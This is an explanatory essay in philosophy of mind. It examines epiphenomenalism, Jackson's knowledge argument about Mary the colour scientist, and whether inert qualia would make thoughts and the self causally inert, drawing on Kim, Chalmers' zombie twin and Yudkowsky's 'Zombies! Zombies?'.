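# Epiphenomenal qualia and whether thoughts and the self can influence the brain

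## Qualia, epiphenomenalism and the colour scientist Mary

Epiphenomenalism is the view that the brain produces the mind, or some part of it, but the mind has no effect on the brain. Suppose someone touches a hot pan, feels pain and pulls their hand away. Most people would say that the pain made them do it, but according to an epiphenomenalist, nerve signals caused both the pain and the movement, and the pain itself had no effect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* calls the view a theory of last resort, which people accept because the alternatives seem even less plausible to them.

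The best-known modern defence of epiphenomenalism is the philosopher Frank Jackson's *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982). Jackson argued only that the felt qualities of experience make no difference to the physical world, not that decisions and beliefs are powerless. Much of the later dispute is about whether this modest version is coherent.

### Felt qualities and thoughts

Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience qualia (singular quale). Jackson's examples include the hurtfulness of pains, the itchiness of itches and the smell of a rose. He contends that a neuroscientist could tell you everything about the physical state of a living brain, including which cells are firing, what set them off and what they will do next, and you could follow it all without having been told about the hurtfulness of pain.

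Beliefs, desires and decisions differ from sensations such as itches because they are about something, and beliefs can also be true or false. William Robinson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999), warns against assuming that an argument about one kind will carry over to the other. For instance, many philosophers hold that what a person's belief is about depends partly on the surroundings. A thought about water is about water because that is the liquid in the local rivers. But the movement of an arm towards a glass depends only on what happens inside the body, so perhaps what the thought is about plays no part in moving the arm. Even if that argument is sound, it gives no reason to think that pain has no effects, since the painfulness of a pain does not seem to depend on the surroundings in this way.

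It is fairly natural to explain a belief by what it does. Believing that it is raining, for example, is in good part being disposed to take an umbrella. The hurtfulness of pain has proved much harder to explain this way, so a philosopher can find it easy to fit beliefs into the workings of the brain and still not know how to account for pain.

Qualia epiphenomenalism is the view that the brain causes qualia but qualia have no physical effects, while thoughts may still act on the brain. General epiphenomenalism extends the claim to all conscious mental states, including decisions.

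### Physicalism and dualism

Physicalism is the doctrine that the world is entirely physical. Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, stressed "entirely" because nobody disputes that the world is largely physical. The encyclopedia article *Mental Causation* gives a more exact version, on which any world that matches ours in every microphysical respect, and contains nothing beyond what that match requires, matches ours in every respect. A copy of all our world's particles and physical laws, with nothing added, would therefore include mental states such as toothaches.

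Dualists deny this. In the seventeenth century, René Descartes took the mind to be an immaterial substance that acted on the body through the pineal gland, a small organ in the brain. Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked him how something that takes up no space could move something that does, and he never found a satisfactory answer. Most dualists today are property dualists. They reject immaterial substances but hold that some properties, above all qualia, are not physical. Laws of nature, which may be called bridging laws, connect these properties to brain states. On this view, a physical copy of a person in a world without the bridging laws would walk and talk but feel nothing. Philosophers call such an imagined duplicate a zombie.

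Dualism alone does not specify the direction of causation between brain and mind. Interactionists hold that each acts on the other, while epiphenomenalists hold that the brain acts on the mind but the mind does not act on the brain.

### The one-way picture

According to epiphenomenalism, a brain state, P1, causes both an experience, M, and the next brain state, P2. P2 causes P3, and so on until a muscle contracts, but M has no effect on anything physical.

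If P1 is the only thing that produces M or P2, then P2 will always follow M, and without M there would have been no P2. But M did not cause P2, just as a falling barometer does not cause the storm that follows it. Low pressure is the common cause of both, and epiphenomenalists claim that brain states are likewise the common causes of our experiences and our behaviour.

In *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), C. D. Broad drew much the same diagram to answer the objection that there would be no bridges if nobody had ever designed one. Broad replied that an epiphenomenalist can agree. Some event in the engineer's brain has two results, one physical and one mental. The physical result leads by physical steps to the bridge, and the mental result is the design and the will to build. If that brain event never occurs without the mental result, there is never a bridge without a design, even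 though the design does not help to produce the bridge. Broad thought this coherent but, at that point in the book, saw no reason to believe it. Some 350 pages later, he concluded on grounds of economy that some form of epiphenomenalism was the most reasonable view, unless there was evidence that minds survive the death of their bodies.

His definition is stricter than the picture requires. Broad took epiphenomenalism to consist of four propositions:

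1. Some events in the body produce events in the mind.
2. Nothing that happens in the mind helps to produce anything in the body.
3. Nothing that happens in the mind helps to produce anything else in the mind.
4. It follows that every mental event has bodily causes and no others.

The third proposition goes beyond the one-way picture, which rules out effects of M on the brain but not on other mental states. Jackson, who defended that picture only for qualia, allowed in passing that they might affect other mental states.

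The word "epiphenomenalism" seems to come from medicine, where an epiphenomenon was a symptom that accompanies a disease without contributing to it. People often credit the word to T. H. Huxley, the Victorian biologist who compared consciousness to the steam whistle of a locomotive. Robinson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, looked for it in Huxley's 1874 essay and his other published work but did not find it; Huxley wrote of automata instead. The earliest use for this view that Robinson could find is in William James's *The Principles of Psychology* of 1890, where the word occurs once, in scare quotes. *Mental Causation* credits the psychologist James Ward in 1903, but that must be wrong, since Robinson also found three articles from the 1890s that use the term.

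### From dualism to epiphenomenalism

The usual reason for denying that the mind affects the brain is causal closure, the principle that every physical event that has a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause. A sufficient cause is one that is enough, in the circumstances, to bring about its effect. When a hand moves, muscles move it, nerve impulses activate the muscles, and other nerve impulses trigger those impulses. Physiologists have found no point in this sequence where the physical causes end and something else is needed. In 1870 Ewald Hering told the Imperial Academy of Sciences in Vienna that brain physiologists should treat the unbroken continuity of material causes as an axiom.

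Closure allows any number of non-physical things to exist, as long as no physical event needs a non-physical cause. It also does not depend on determinism. In a world with chance, it is the claim that earlier physical events fix the probability of each later one.

Now take someone who already accepts dualism about pain, and follow the reasoning:

1. The pain of a burn is not a physical event.
2. The withdrawal of the hand has a sufficient physical cause.
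3. If the pain nevertheless contributes to the withdrawal, then either it alters the course of physical events or it supplies a second cause where there was already enough.
4. It does not alter the course of physical events, because that would break closure.
5. It does not supply a second cause.
6. So the pain does not contribute to the withdrawal.

The fourth line rules out Descartes's view, because a thought that changed the shape of the pineal gland, however slightly, would move something that no physical force had moved. The fifth line needs more defence, because events do sometimes have two sufficient causes. Caesar, for example, probably received more than one wound that would have killed him. But this would have to happen every time anyone acted on a feeling. It also wouldn't preserve what people mean when they insist that pain matters, which is that they would have behaved differently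 without it. The nerve signals would have moved the hand anyway. Robinson adds that nobody could ever have evidence for the extra cause, because the physical one is always sufficient.

All of this assumes dualism in the first line and gives no argument for it. A physicalist rejects that line and identifies the pain with a brain event, so the pain has all of that event's effects. An interactionist accepts the first line and rejects the second. How plausible this is depends on the evidence for closure, which is good but indirect. Chemists and biologists once took special chemical and vital forces seriously, but abandoned them after quantum mechanics explained chemical bonding and molecular biology did much the same for living things. The case for closure is an induction from this impressive record, and an interactionist can reply that the conscious brain is exactly where one should expect the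 induction to fail. Broad considered the arguments against two-way action worthless, but most dualists since have been less confident. According to Yujin Nagasawa (2009), in *The Knowledge Argument and Epiphenomenalism*, most contemporary dualists prefer epiphenomenalism to interactionism because it respects closure.

### Events and their properties

"Pain causes nothing" can mean two things, and an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops, shows the difference. A soprano sings the word "freedom" on a high C and a window shatters. The singing breaks the window because of its pitch and loudness, not because of what the word means. A nonsense syllable sung just as loudly on the same note would also break it.

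Event epiphenomenalism, also called token epiphenomenalism, holds that mental events cause nothing, just as a locomotive's whistle does not affect its engine. Property epiphenomenalism, or type epiphenomenalism, holds that mental events may have effects, but only because of their physical properties, just as a sung word can shatter a glass because of its pitch and volume, whatever it means. The property version is a problem even for many physicalists. Donald Davidson argued in 1970 that each mental event is a physical event, which makes mental events causes. Critics replied that, on his account, the mental properties of these events still contribute nothing to their effects.

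Jackson's claim is about the properties of mental events. His argument allows that when someone burns a hand, the event in their head may cause them to pull it away, but he denied that the painfulness of that event contributes to the movement.

### Mary

All of this assumes that non-physical qualia exist. Jackson's short argument for them was that nothing physical captures the smell of a rose, so physicalism is false. He thought this a perfectly good argument but saw that it would persuade only people who already agreed, so he looked for premises that others would accept.

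Jackson began with a man called Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into the same two heaps every time. Fred sees two colours where everyone else sees red, and they look as different to him as yellow and blue. Jackson argued that investigators could learn everything about Fred's eyes and brain and still not know what the extra colour is like.

Jackson's second case became famous. Mary is a brilliant scientist who specialises in the neurophysiology of vision but has to study the world from a black-and-white room, through a black-and-white television. She acquires all the physical information there is about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky, including which wavelengths reach the retina, how the nervous system responds, and how this leads the vocal cords to contract and the lungs to push out air, producing the sentence "The sky is blue". Jackson thought it obvious that she would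 learn something when she was let out or given a colour television.

Jackson's own tidier statement of the knowledge argument, from 1986, runs roughly as follows:

1. Before her release, Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people.
2. Yet at that point something about other people is still unknown to her, since she finds it out only when she leaves the room.
3. Therefore there are truths about other people that the physicalist's account leaves out.

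If the world were entirely physical, Jackson reasoned, complete physical knowledge would be complete knowledge, and Mary would have had nothing left to learn.

The argument depends on what Mary did not know about other people's experiences. A physicalist can admit that she learns about her own experience of red, because she had no such experience before she left the room and there was nothing about it to know. But other people had been seeing red all along, and on her release Mary realises that their experiences had a feature she had missed throughout her research. Jackson also denied that the gap in her knowledge was a failure of imagination or logic. Whether or not she could have imagined red, she did not know what seeing it was like. When she sees her first tomato, she will not say that she could have worked this out with a little more effort.

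Similar stories existed before 1982. Broad imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical powers who knows the exact microscopic structure of ammonia but cannot predict how it smells. A physicalist could simply insist that the archangel would know the smell, which would end the discussion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* points out that Mary's release makes this reply harder to defend, because anyone who holds that she already knew must explain why she seems to learn something.

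The intuition is certainly widespread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* cites a 2022 survey in which 82% of respondents answered that Mary, while still in the room, would not know what it is like to see red. That does little to settle the matter, though, because many physicalists would give the same answer. What they dispute is whether her ignorance was ignorance of a fact. There are three main replies of this kind:

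- **Ability.** David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow hold that Mary gains no information, only abilities, such as being able to imagine, remember and recognise experiences of red.
- **Acquaintance.** Earl Conee holds that she becomes directly acquainted with a quality about which she already knew all the facts.
- **Old fact, new concept.** Terence Horgan, Brian Loar and many others hold that she does gain factual knowledge, but of a fact she already knew under a physical description, much as someone might know that the evening star is a planet and then learn the same thing about the morning star.

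In 1982, Jackson accepted the argument's conclusion and then had to say what qualia do. He thought that claiming they affect the brain would make him sound like "someone who believes in fairies", so he maintained that they have no effect there. He later gave up the argument and became a physicalist.

Mary learns something about the world because her first experience of red has a certain quality. On Jackson's view, that quality has no effect on her brain, so it doesn't affect her voice when she tells people what she has learned.

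## The argument from inert qualia to inert thoughts and an inert self

Jackson needs Mary to learn something from the redness she sees, or the knowledge argument fails. He also needs the redness to have no effect on her brain, or a physical event would have a non-physical cause. But people act on what they learn. If the redness affects Mary's mind, and her mind affects how her mouth moves, it is hard to see how the redness could have no effect on those movements.

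### Jackson's concession

In 1982 Jackson defended only the claim that qualia have no physical effects. He took no firm position on whether they affect the rest of the mind, but he suggested that perhaps one has to hold that having a quale "makes a difference to other mental states though not to anything physical". He thought the question of how people become aware of their qualia pointed in that direction. Presumably this is because, if the itchiness of an itch made no difference even to your noticing it, it would be odd to say that you had noticed the itchiness.

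A footnote here cites Jackson's 1972 review of Keith Campbell's book *Body and Mind*, which appeared ten years before the Mary thought experiment. According to Nagasawa's *Australian Dualism*, the book defends a version of property dualism. Robinson's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Campbell's book with making clear that an argument about sensations may not work for beliefs. A philosopher who separates sensations from beliefs that sharply has to explain how they connect, and Jackson's concession at least begins to do so.

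Baysan, in *Rejecting Epiphobia*, sorts epiphenomenalism into eight kinds according to whether all mental items lack effects or only some, whether they lack effects everywhere or only in the physical world, and whether they lack them in every sense or only in the sense that matters most. Jackson's kind is "partial downward" epiphenomenalism, on which only qualia lack effects, and only in the physical world. For example, the reddish quality of an experience could contribute to someone's awareness of a red object without affecting their nervous system.

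This has a consequence that Jackson did not mention. If a belief is a brain state, whatever affects the belief affects something physical. Epiphenomenal qualia affect nothing physical, so any mental states they affect cannot be brain states. Someone who hoped to explain beliefs through neuroscience and treat only qualia as non-physical will therefore have to treat some beliefs, including Mary's, as non-physical too.

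### Three claims that conflict

The dispute is about three claims, each of which has a good deal going for it:

1. Qualia have no physical effects.
2. Qualia cause changes in what a person learns or thinks.
3. What a person learns or thinks has physical effects.

Dualists who accept causal closure have a strong reason to say that qualia have no physical effects. Mary's story seems to require that qualia change what she thinks. It is ordinary for one mental state to cause another, and *Mental Causation* notes that this happens whenever someone plans, remembers or solves a problem. Before reading philosophy, hardly anyone doubts that thoughts move bodies.

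Here is what happens when Mary sees her first tomato, if all three are true:

1. The redness of her experience causes her to believe "so this is what red is like".
2. That belief causes her to say so.
3. A cause of a cause of an event is itself a cause of that event.
4. So the redness causes her to say so.
5. Speaking is a physical event, in which vocal cords contract and air moves.
6. So the redness has a physical effect, and it is false that qualia have none.

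The three claims alone leave a small gap, because qualia might change some thoughts while other thoughts move the body. Mary's case closes this gap, since the belief she gets from the redness is the one she voices.

Mary's knowledge in her room makes the clash sharper. She had all the physical information, and Jackson counted information about what a nervous system is likely to do as physical. Given causal closure, she could therefore have worked out beforehand what sounds she would make on seeing a tomato, or at least how probable they were. She could have written down "so this is what red is like" without knowing what red is like, and the experience of red would then have contributed nothing to the sounds she made.

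Critics noticed early that Jackson's way of telling the story makes this hard to accept. He insisted that Mary would not say "ho, hum" when she saw colour. Nagasawa reports that the philosopher Neil Campbell (not the Keith Campbell of the 1972 review) objected in 2003 that if Mary behaves differently because of what she has learned, then qualia do affect the physical world. Stjernberg says in *Not So Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1999) that the description of her release is full of causal language. If "epiphenomenal" means having no effects at all, an epiphenomenalist can say that seeing the tomato causes new qualia, but not that those qualia cause knowledge. Jackson's concession allows him to say both, as long as the knowledge has no physical effects.

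Robinson puts the same dilemma in terms of pain, so it does not depend on imaginary scientists. If pains have no physical effects, then either they do not cause the belief that one is in pain, or that belief has no physical effects either. Suppose someone with toothache notices that it hurts and rings the dentist. If the ache caused the belief that it hurts, and the belief caused the call, then the ache had a physical effect.

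### Whether causation carries through

The derivation relies on causation being transitive, meaning that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. Robinson distinguishes causation from direct causation, which isn't transitive. The first domino in a row directly topples only its neighbour, but it causes the last one to fall because a chain of direct causes connects them. If "cause" means being connected by such a chain, then causation is transitive, as the derivation requires.

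In ordinary talk, people don't always say that A caused C when A caused B and B caused C. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but few people would say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive.

A second sort of failure matters more here, because Jackson's claim is about properties. Baysan's example is a red brick that breaks a window. The brick's mass and rigidity help to break the glass, but its colour does not. If someone had painted the brick, the painter would have made it red, and the red brick would have broken the window, but the painter would not have contributed to the breakage. The chain fails because the painter supplied the brick's colour, not the mass that helped to break the glass.

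The argument needs a more careful statement. It works if the redness gives Mary's belief some feature, and the belief leads her to act because it has that feature. Her first words are a poor test of this, because she might still have said "so this is what red is like" if tomatoes had looked to her the way limes look to other people. But suppose she finds the look of red thrilling and has her bedroom painted red. If red had looked dull to her, she would have left the walls white, so what she does depends on what the experience taught her. Similarly, the patient with a toothache rings the dentist because the tooth hurts, not merely because she has a belief about a tooth.

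Someone can still hold that the belief moves Mary for reasons unconnected with anything the redness supplied. That position is worth taking seriously, but it amounts to denying that what the redness changed in her thinking has any physical effects, which is no longer a doubt about transitivity.

### Whether part of a thought can act

The obvious way to develop that position is to divide the thought in two. Mary's new belief would have a physical part, a pattern of activity in her brain, and a felt part, which the redness supplies. The physical part would send the signals to her mouth. David Chalmers, a dualist who takes epiphenomenalism seriously, holds something close to this. As Robinson describes his view, an experience does not have to cause the belief about it, because the experience is part of that belief.

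This is coherent. A brick can break a window even though its colour plays no part in the breaking, and a belief might likewise move someone's mouth even though its felt part has no effect. If so, one inert part does not make the whole thought inert.

However, this account saves less than it first seems to. The physical part of the belief would have moved Mary's mouth in the same way without the felt part. Her zombie twin has the physical part too and says the same words on seeing a tomato. Mary already knew all about the physical part before her release. That day she learned what was missing from the physical story, and on this account the missing part contributes nothing to anything she says or does. So her belief has physical effects, in the way that a red brick has effects, but it is doubtful whether what she learned has any.

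### How far the inertness spreads

Stjernberg drew a much larger conclusion, that inert qualia lead to general epiphenomenalism. He agreed with Jackson that qualia had better affect other mental states, because otherwise no one could remember what a quale was like or want the same chocolate cake again. But he suggested that mental phenomena are so closely connected that "either all mental phenomena are epiphenomenal, or none are". He introduced this idea as plausible on its face, but by the end of the paper he treated the step from inert qualia to general epiphenomenalism as established.

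The derivation alone does not show that all thoughts are inert. If the taste of the cake has no physical effects, nothing the taste causes can have any, because the taste would then have them too. But inertness passes only from causes to their effects, not from effects back to causes. The decision to bite into a lemon comes before the sour taste, so the taste's inertness does not imply that the decision is inert. Nor does it imply that a thought is inert if no quale has influenced it, as may be the case when someone adds 17 and 26.

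How many thoughts result from qualia depends on how much is attributed to the qualia and how much to the brain processes that accompany them. The look of rain may add nothing to the belief that it is raining, since the visual system can detect streaks of water on a window, and a machine without experience could do the same. It is much harder to say this about the belief that the rain looks dreary, or that a tooth hurts. A cautious version of the argument covers only phenomenal beliefs, which are beliefs about one's own experience, and whatever follows from them.

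If qualia are inert, so are the many thoughts and decisions they contribute to. The taste of a cake leads to a memory, the memory to a craving a week later, and the craving to a decision to walk to the bakery. The decision is then inert too, even if it had other sources, such as knowing the opening hours. If the taste contributed to the decision, and the decision moved the legs because of that contribution, then the taste helped to move the legs, which an inert taste cannot do.

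The safest conclusion is that if qualia are inert, any thought they change is also inert to the extent that they change it. Showing that other thoughts are inert would take a different argument.

### The felt character of thinking

The argument from inert qualia to inert thoughts can be made if thinking itself has a felt character. Horgan and Tienson (2002) describe a common view that how a mental state feels is independent of what it is about. On this view, pains and itches have a felt character but are not about anything, while beliefs and desires are about things but have no felt character of their own. Jackson's list of qualia fits this view badly because it includes pangs of jealousy, which are hard to have without a thought about a rival.

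Some philosophers reject this picture and hold that there are cognitive experiences, which involve the use of concepts and do not reduce to sensations or images. In *Does Cognitive Phenomenology Support Dualism?*, Saad (2024) lists candidates such as having a word on the tip of one's tongue, feeling confused, and hearing a sentence and understanding it. Saad builds on Philip Goff's version of the Mary story, in which a man hears the word "plus" and experiences it as meaning addition. Mary knows everything about the inside of his brain. Goff thought she still could not tell that the man experiences the word as meaning addition rather than "quus", an operation that gives the same answers as addition except for some pairs of very large numbers.

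Saad's improved version gives Mary more to start with:

1. Mary knows all the physical facts about someone, and also all the facts about that person's sensations.
2. When she gains access to what the person's thinking is like, she learns something further.
3. So there is a fact about what thinking is like that is neither a physical fact nor a fact about sensations.

Letting her know about the sensations in advance ensures that anything new comes from the thinking.

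Saad uses this to support dualism and does not discuss epiphenomenalism. But a dualist who holds that qualia are inert cannot easily make an exception for the qualia of thinking. If the felt side of thinking consists of qualia, it has no physical effects either. This argument does not depend on a chain of causes or a premise about transitivity, and it applies to someone doing sums in the dark as much as to Mary seeing a tomato.

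The argument's weak point is its assumption that the special feelings exist. Saad grants that sensory experiences are less controversial and more vivid, and admits to being unable to tell the feel of "plus" meaning plus from the feel of "minus" meaning minus. Even if these feelings exist, the argument applies only to the felt side of a thought. How damaging its conclusion is depends on what the felt side contributes to the thought. On one popular view, the feeling alone determines what some thoughts are about. If so, a thought's being about addition would play no part in producing the answer. On other views, the feeling only helps determine what the thought is about, or merely accompanies hoping or judging, and the thought could have an unfelt side that has effects.

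### The one-way picture in equations

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, give the one-way picture a formal statement. Let x be the physical state of a system, for instance the activity and connections of its neurons. Let v be everything else that matters to how x develops, and let X be a higher-level state, such as a belief. Then X is an epiphenomenon if two things hold. First, a law p fixes the next physical state from the present one, without any mention of X:

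(next x, next v) = p(x, v)

Second, a function b fixes X from the physical state at the same moment, so that X can never change unless x does:

X = b(x)

The belief X still drops out if you write it into the physical law. Suppose, in simplified form, that the next physical state is p(x, v, X). Since X is just b(x), you can substitute it and get p(x, v, b(x)), which depends on x and v alone.

Let Q be a quale, with Q = b(x), and let T be a thought that depends partly on Q, so that next T = g(x, Q). Jackson allows Q to appear in the equation for T but not in the one for x. But if thoughts move the body, T must appear in the equation for x, so x depends on Q through T.

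Something can drop out of a description by substitution and still have effects. The temperature of a gas is a function of how its molecules move, so a description of the molecules can leave temperature out, yet hot gas still bursts containers. Ohmura and colleagues acknowledge that organisms respond to such things as temperature and acidity, but set these cases aside as details of implementation that don't affect the dispute about epiphenomenalism. That seems too hasty, because the same two lines of mathematics fit two different readings of b. Ohmura and colleagues describe b as constitution, meaning that the lower state makes up the higher one and does not cause it. A dualist would read b as a bridging law, by which the brain produces something extra. If brain activity makes up the belief, as molecular motion makes up temperature, the belief can share in what the activity does. If the belief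 is an extra product and does not appear in the physical law, it does nothing physical.

### From thoughts to the self

It may seem that a person could survive all this. My thoughts might be inert while I go on moving my arms. To rule that out, the argument needs one more premise:

1. No thought or decision has physical effects.
2. A self acts on the physical world only through its thoughts and decisions.
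3. So no self has physical effects.

Line 2 is an addition that does not follow from anything in Jackson or Stjernberg. It is natural enough, since deciding to raise an arm seems to distinguish raising it from having it go up in a spasm. Line 1 also has to cover every decision, because if only phenomenal beliefs and their consequences were inert, a self could still act through its other thoughts.

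Some philosophers would reject line 2. Ohmura and colleagues contrast two traditions in the theory of action. In one, a person's beliefs and desires cause the action. One objection is that this makes the "I" unnecessary. In the other, which they associate with Roderick Chisholm and Helen Steward among others, the agent causes the action. An agent of this kind could act even if its thoughts did nothing. But if a non-physical agent moves an arm, that breaks causal closure, as Descartes's soul did. A dualist who made qualia inert to respect closure can hardly accept such an agent.

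The conclusion that the self is inert is easier to avoid if the self is identical with the brain. Brains have physical effects all the time, many of them without conscious thought, such as keeping the lungs going. So if I am my brain, I do move my arm. That leaves open whether I move it because of what I think. If my conscious thoughts are inert, I move my arm in much the same sense as I regulate my breathing, and most people want much more agency than that. Claiming more agency requires saying that thoughts are also brain events and have the effects of brain events, which means rejecting line 1. This reply fails if the self is only a stream of experience, because such a self has no physical part to act with.

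Ohmura and colleagues propose another way out, giving the "I" its own law. In their model, a list of symbols specifies a goal for the system, for example that two of its operations should give the same result in either order. The physical level keeps adjusting to reduce its deviation from this goal, somewhat as a heating system adjusts to a thermostat. The list changes by a separate law, which plays the role of the "I". Because the list is not a function of x, substitution does not eliminate it.

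They maintain that such a system could exist without violating any physical law, which seems right. But any actual system would have to store the list somewhere, in neurons or in a chip. If we count that storage as part of the physical state, the whole system follows physical law again, as closure requires. The "I" in this model has effects because it belongs to a physical control system. The model therefore supports a causal role for a self that is part of the brain, but not for a self that is not physical.

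### Which claim to give up

Physicalists and interactionists both hold that qualia have physical effects. For physicalists, the redness of Mary's experience is something physical in her brain and has whatever effects such things have, so the knowledge argument must go wrong somewhere. Interactionists agree with Jackson that the redness is not physical, but they think it affects the brain and therefore reject causal closure.

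Those who hold that qualia are inert but thoughts are not have to deny that qualia cause changes in what a person thinks, at least in any respect that matters to behaviour. They can say that a brain event causes both Mary's experience and her belief, or, like Chalmers, that the experience is part of the belief and not its cause. Daniel Dennett, who doubts that qualia exist, also rejects the claim that they change our thoughts.

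General epiphenomenalists deny that thoughts have physical effects. They can accept everything Jackson conceded, including that redness teaches Mary something, because on their view nothing she learns affects her muscles. Nagasawa likewise uses the concession to allow that her experience causes her knowledge but not her exclamation. Jackson's 1982 paper leads to general epiphenomenalism if one takes the concession at face value, though he never said he accepted that view.

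Stjernberg found the physicalist way out more attractive, but still very unattractive, because nobody knew how to fit qualia into physics. Jackson eventually took the physicalist way out too. In his later *Postscript on Qualia*, he wrote that our entitlement to beliefs about what we do not observe depends on "causal impacts of the right kinds", and that the knowledge argument leaves us to explain why the intuition about Mary is so strong.

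## The view that only qualia are inert and thoughts still move the body

Most people who believe that qualia are inert still want their thoughts to move their bodies. When they open a window because a room is stuffy, they may reluctantly accept that the felt stuffiness did not move their arm, as long as the decision did. One way to defend this view is to deny that qualia affect what a person thinks. The feeling then cannot move the body by causing a thought, so the derivation that made trouble for Jackson is blocked.

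### Campbell, Jackson and Kim

Keith Campbell defended this position in *Body and Mind* (1970) and called it a new epiphenomenalism. The old version treated everything mental as a by-product of the brain. Campbell thought that materialists were right about most of the mind, and that the states which make people act are brain states with ordinary physical effects. But he could not fit how things feel into their account. He imagined an "imitation man" whose brain works just as ours do but who feels no pain and sees no colours. Presumably this man would still hold a burnt hand under the tap and complain about it. His beliefs and wants, if they are brain states, would affect his behaviour as much as anyone's.

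Jackson's stated thesis in 1982 was equally modest. He suggested that qualia might affect other mental states, but anyone who takes beliefs to be brain states has to reject that suggestion.

Why should the line fall between thoughts and feelings? Jaegwon Kim gave a careful answer in his 2005 book *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*. Kim is best known for arguing that, if the physical world is causally closed, a mental property can have effects only if it reduces to physical properties. So he needed to know which mental properties reduce. His test has three stages:

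1. Say what job the mental state does, meaning what usually brings it about and what it usually leads to.
2. Find the brain state that does this job.
3. Conclude that, on each occasion, being in the mental state is nothing more than being in that brain state, and so has the same effects.

Someone who wants to catch the 8.15 train keeps looking at the clock, walks faster when late and is annoyed to find the platform empty. If a brain state produces all this, given the person's other beliefs, then wanting to catch the train involves nothing more. Kim thought that beliefs and desires in general can be explained this way, so they are physical and can move the body.

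Feelings fail at the first stage because a list of what pain does, such as making people wince and avoid hot pans, leaves out how pain feels. The same problem arises with colours. Two people's colour experiences might be the reverse of each other's, and both would still stop at the right traffic lights and pick the ripe fruit, so the function of colour vision doesn't determine how each colour looks.

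According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kim argued that no one could define qualia in terms of function by reflecting on the concept, so they cannot be reduced and therefore have no effects. He called them the "mental residue". The reviewer objected that something might resist this kind of reduction and still be physical in some weaker sense, and that Kim never explained why qualia could not be like this. The objection is fair, and physicalists who think that Mary learns an old fact under a new concept would say the same about redness.

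Kim tried to save some causal role for qualia. According to Princeton University Press's summary, he held that the similarities and differences between qualia show up in behaviour and can therefore be reduced, and that these matter most for thinking. A driver needs red and green to look different, but it doesn't matter which way each of them looks. This saves less than one might hope, because the effects come from the ability to tell the two colours apart, and that ability would survive if the looks themselves were absent. A camera that sorts tomatoes by wavelength also registers a difference between red and green, and so would a zombie.

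In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), David Chalmers similarly distinguished a psychological sense of "mental", in which a state is mental because of its part in producing behaviour, from a phenomenal sense, in which it is mental because of how it feels. Many reviewers took him for an epiphenomenalist, but he rejected the label in *Reviews and such for The Conscious Mind*, a page on his website. He said there that he was well disposed to a different view, on which experience, or some simpler forerunner of it, is the inner nature of physical things. He does not hold epiphenomenalism, but he defends it because he thinks the usual objections to it fail.

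### Mary's release without a causal link

On this view, Mary's first sight of a tomato goes as follows:

1. Light from the tomato sets off a state in her visual system.
2. By a bridging law, that state produces the redness of her experience.
3. By ordinary nerve signals, the same state produces another brain state, which is her belief that this is what red is like.
4. The belief makes her say so.

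The redness and the belief occur together because they have a common cause, although neither produces the other. An everyday case makes this seem less strange. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who touches a hot stove pulls the hand away before feeling any pain. In milder cases the pain seems to come first and cause the movement, but an epiphenomenalist can say that it doesn't cause the movement there either.

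In *The Paradox of Phenomenal Judgment and Causality*, Chris Naegle (2012) considers the epiphenomenalist reply that the physical effects of red light can explain the change in what Mary says, as long as some non-causal relation to the redness makes her belief count as knowledge. Naegle thinks the first part of this reply is possible but hard to maintain, and the second part obviously needs an explanation.

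Suppose a surgeon had reached into Mary's brain while she was still in the black-and-white room and triggered the state in the third step, skipping the first two. She would have announced that she now knew what red was like, without ever having experienced red. If her belief is just that brain state, she would have had the same belief that she gets from the tomato. It is hard to accept that this belief is what she gained by leaving the room.

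### The paradox of phenomenal judgment

Chalmers put the problem in its most extreme form by imagining his own zombie twin, who has no experiences but writes chapter after chapter on the mysteries of consciousness, professes a particular love for deep greens and purples, and argues with zombie materialists. Materialism is true in the twin's world, so something physical must explain why he says all this. Chalmers's brain goes through the same steps, so the same explanation works equally well for him. Since that explanation doesn't involve experience, his experiences play no part in explaining why he says he has them, a situation he called "at once delightful and disturbing".

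He called this the paradox of phenomenal judgment. He uses "judgment" to mean the functional side of a belief, which a zombie would also have.

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker had already, in 1975, turned a similar thought into an argument about knowledge. His version concerned beings that function as people do but have no experience. Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, restated it for exact physical duplicates, which makes it harder to answer. With the example of an itch, which Helen Yetter-Chappell (2022), in *Dualism all the way down*, uses in her own restatement, it runs:

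1. If qualia are inert products of the brain, a person with an itch could have a zombie twin.
2. The same things happen in both brains, and both mouths say "itchiness feels like this".
3. So the twin has the same belief as the person, and the same mechanism formed it.
4. The twin's belief is false, and nothing justifies it.
5. If a mechanism yields an unjustified belief in the twin, it cannot yield a justified one in the person.
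6. So the person's belief about the itch is unjustified.
7. But people are plainly justified in believing that their itches feel as they do.
8. So qualia are not inert products of the brain.

Kim's account of belief makes the third step very hard to reject. It defines a belief as whatever state plays a certain causal role, and the zombie twin's brain has a state that plays that role, so the twin has the belief. The definition that allows beliefs to move the body therefore also allows zombies to have them.

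### Yudkowsky's question

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in the blog post *Zombies! Zombies?*, asked the more basic question of what makes a philosopher write about consciousness. When a philosopher types the word "zombie", one can trace the keystrokes back through the muscles, the spinal cord and the motor cortex to the inner monologue that first put the thought into words. Every cause along the way is also present in the philosopher's zombie twin, so if consciousness plays no part in the twin's typing, it plays no part in the philosopher's either.

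Yudkowsky thought that people overlook this because they picture consciousness as a passive listener who hears the inner monologue but takes no part in it. This makes it seem easy to remove the listener and leave everything else unchanged. But when someone closes their eyes, attends to their own awareness and says aloud that they are aware of being aware, the listener seems to have moved their lips. He compared the mistake to that of someone who pokes a mysterious black box left by aliens, gets no response and decides that it has no effects, forgetting that they can see it and feel its weight.

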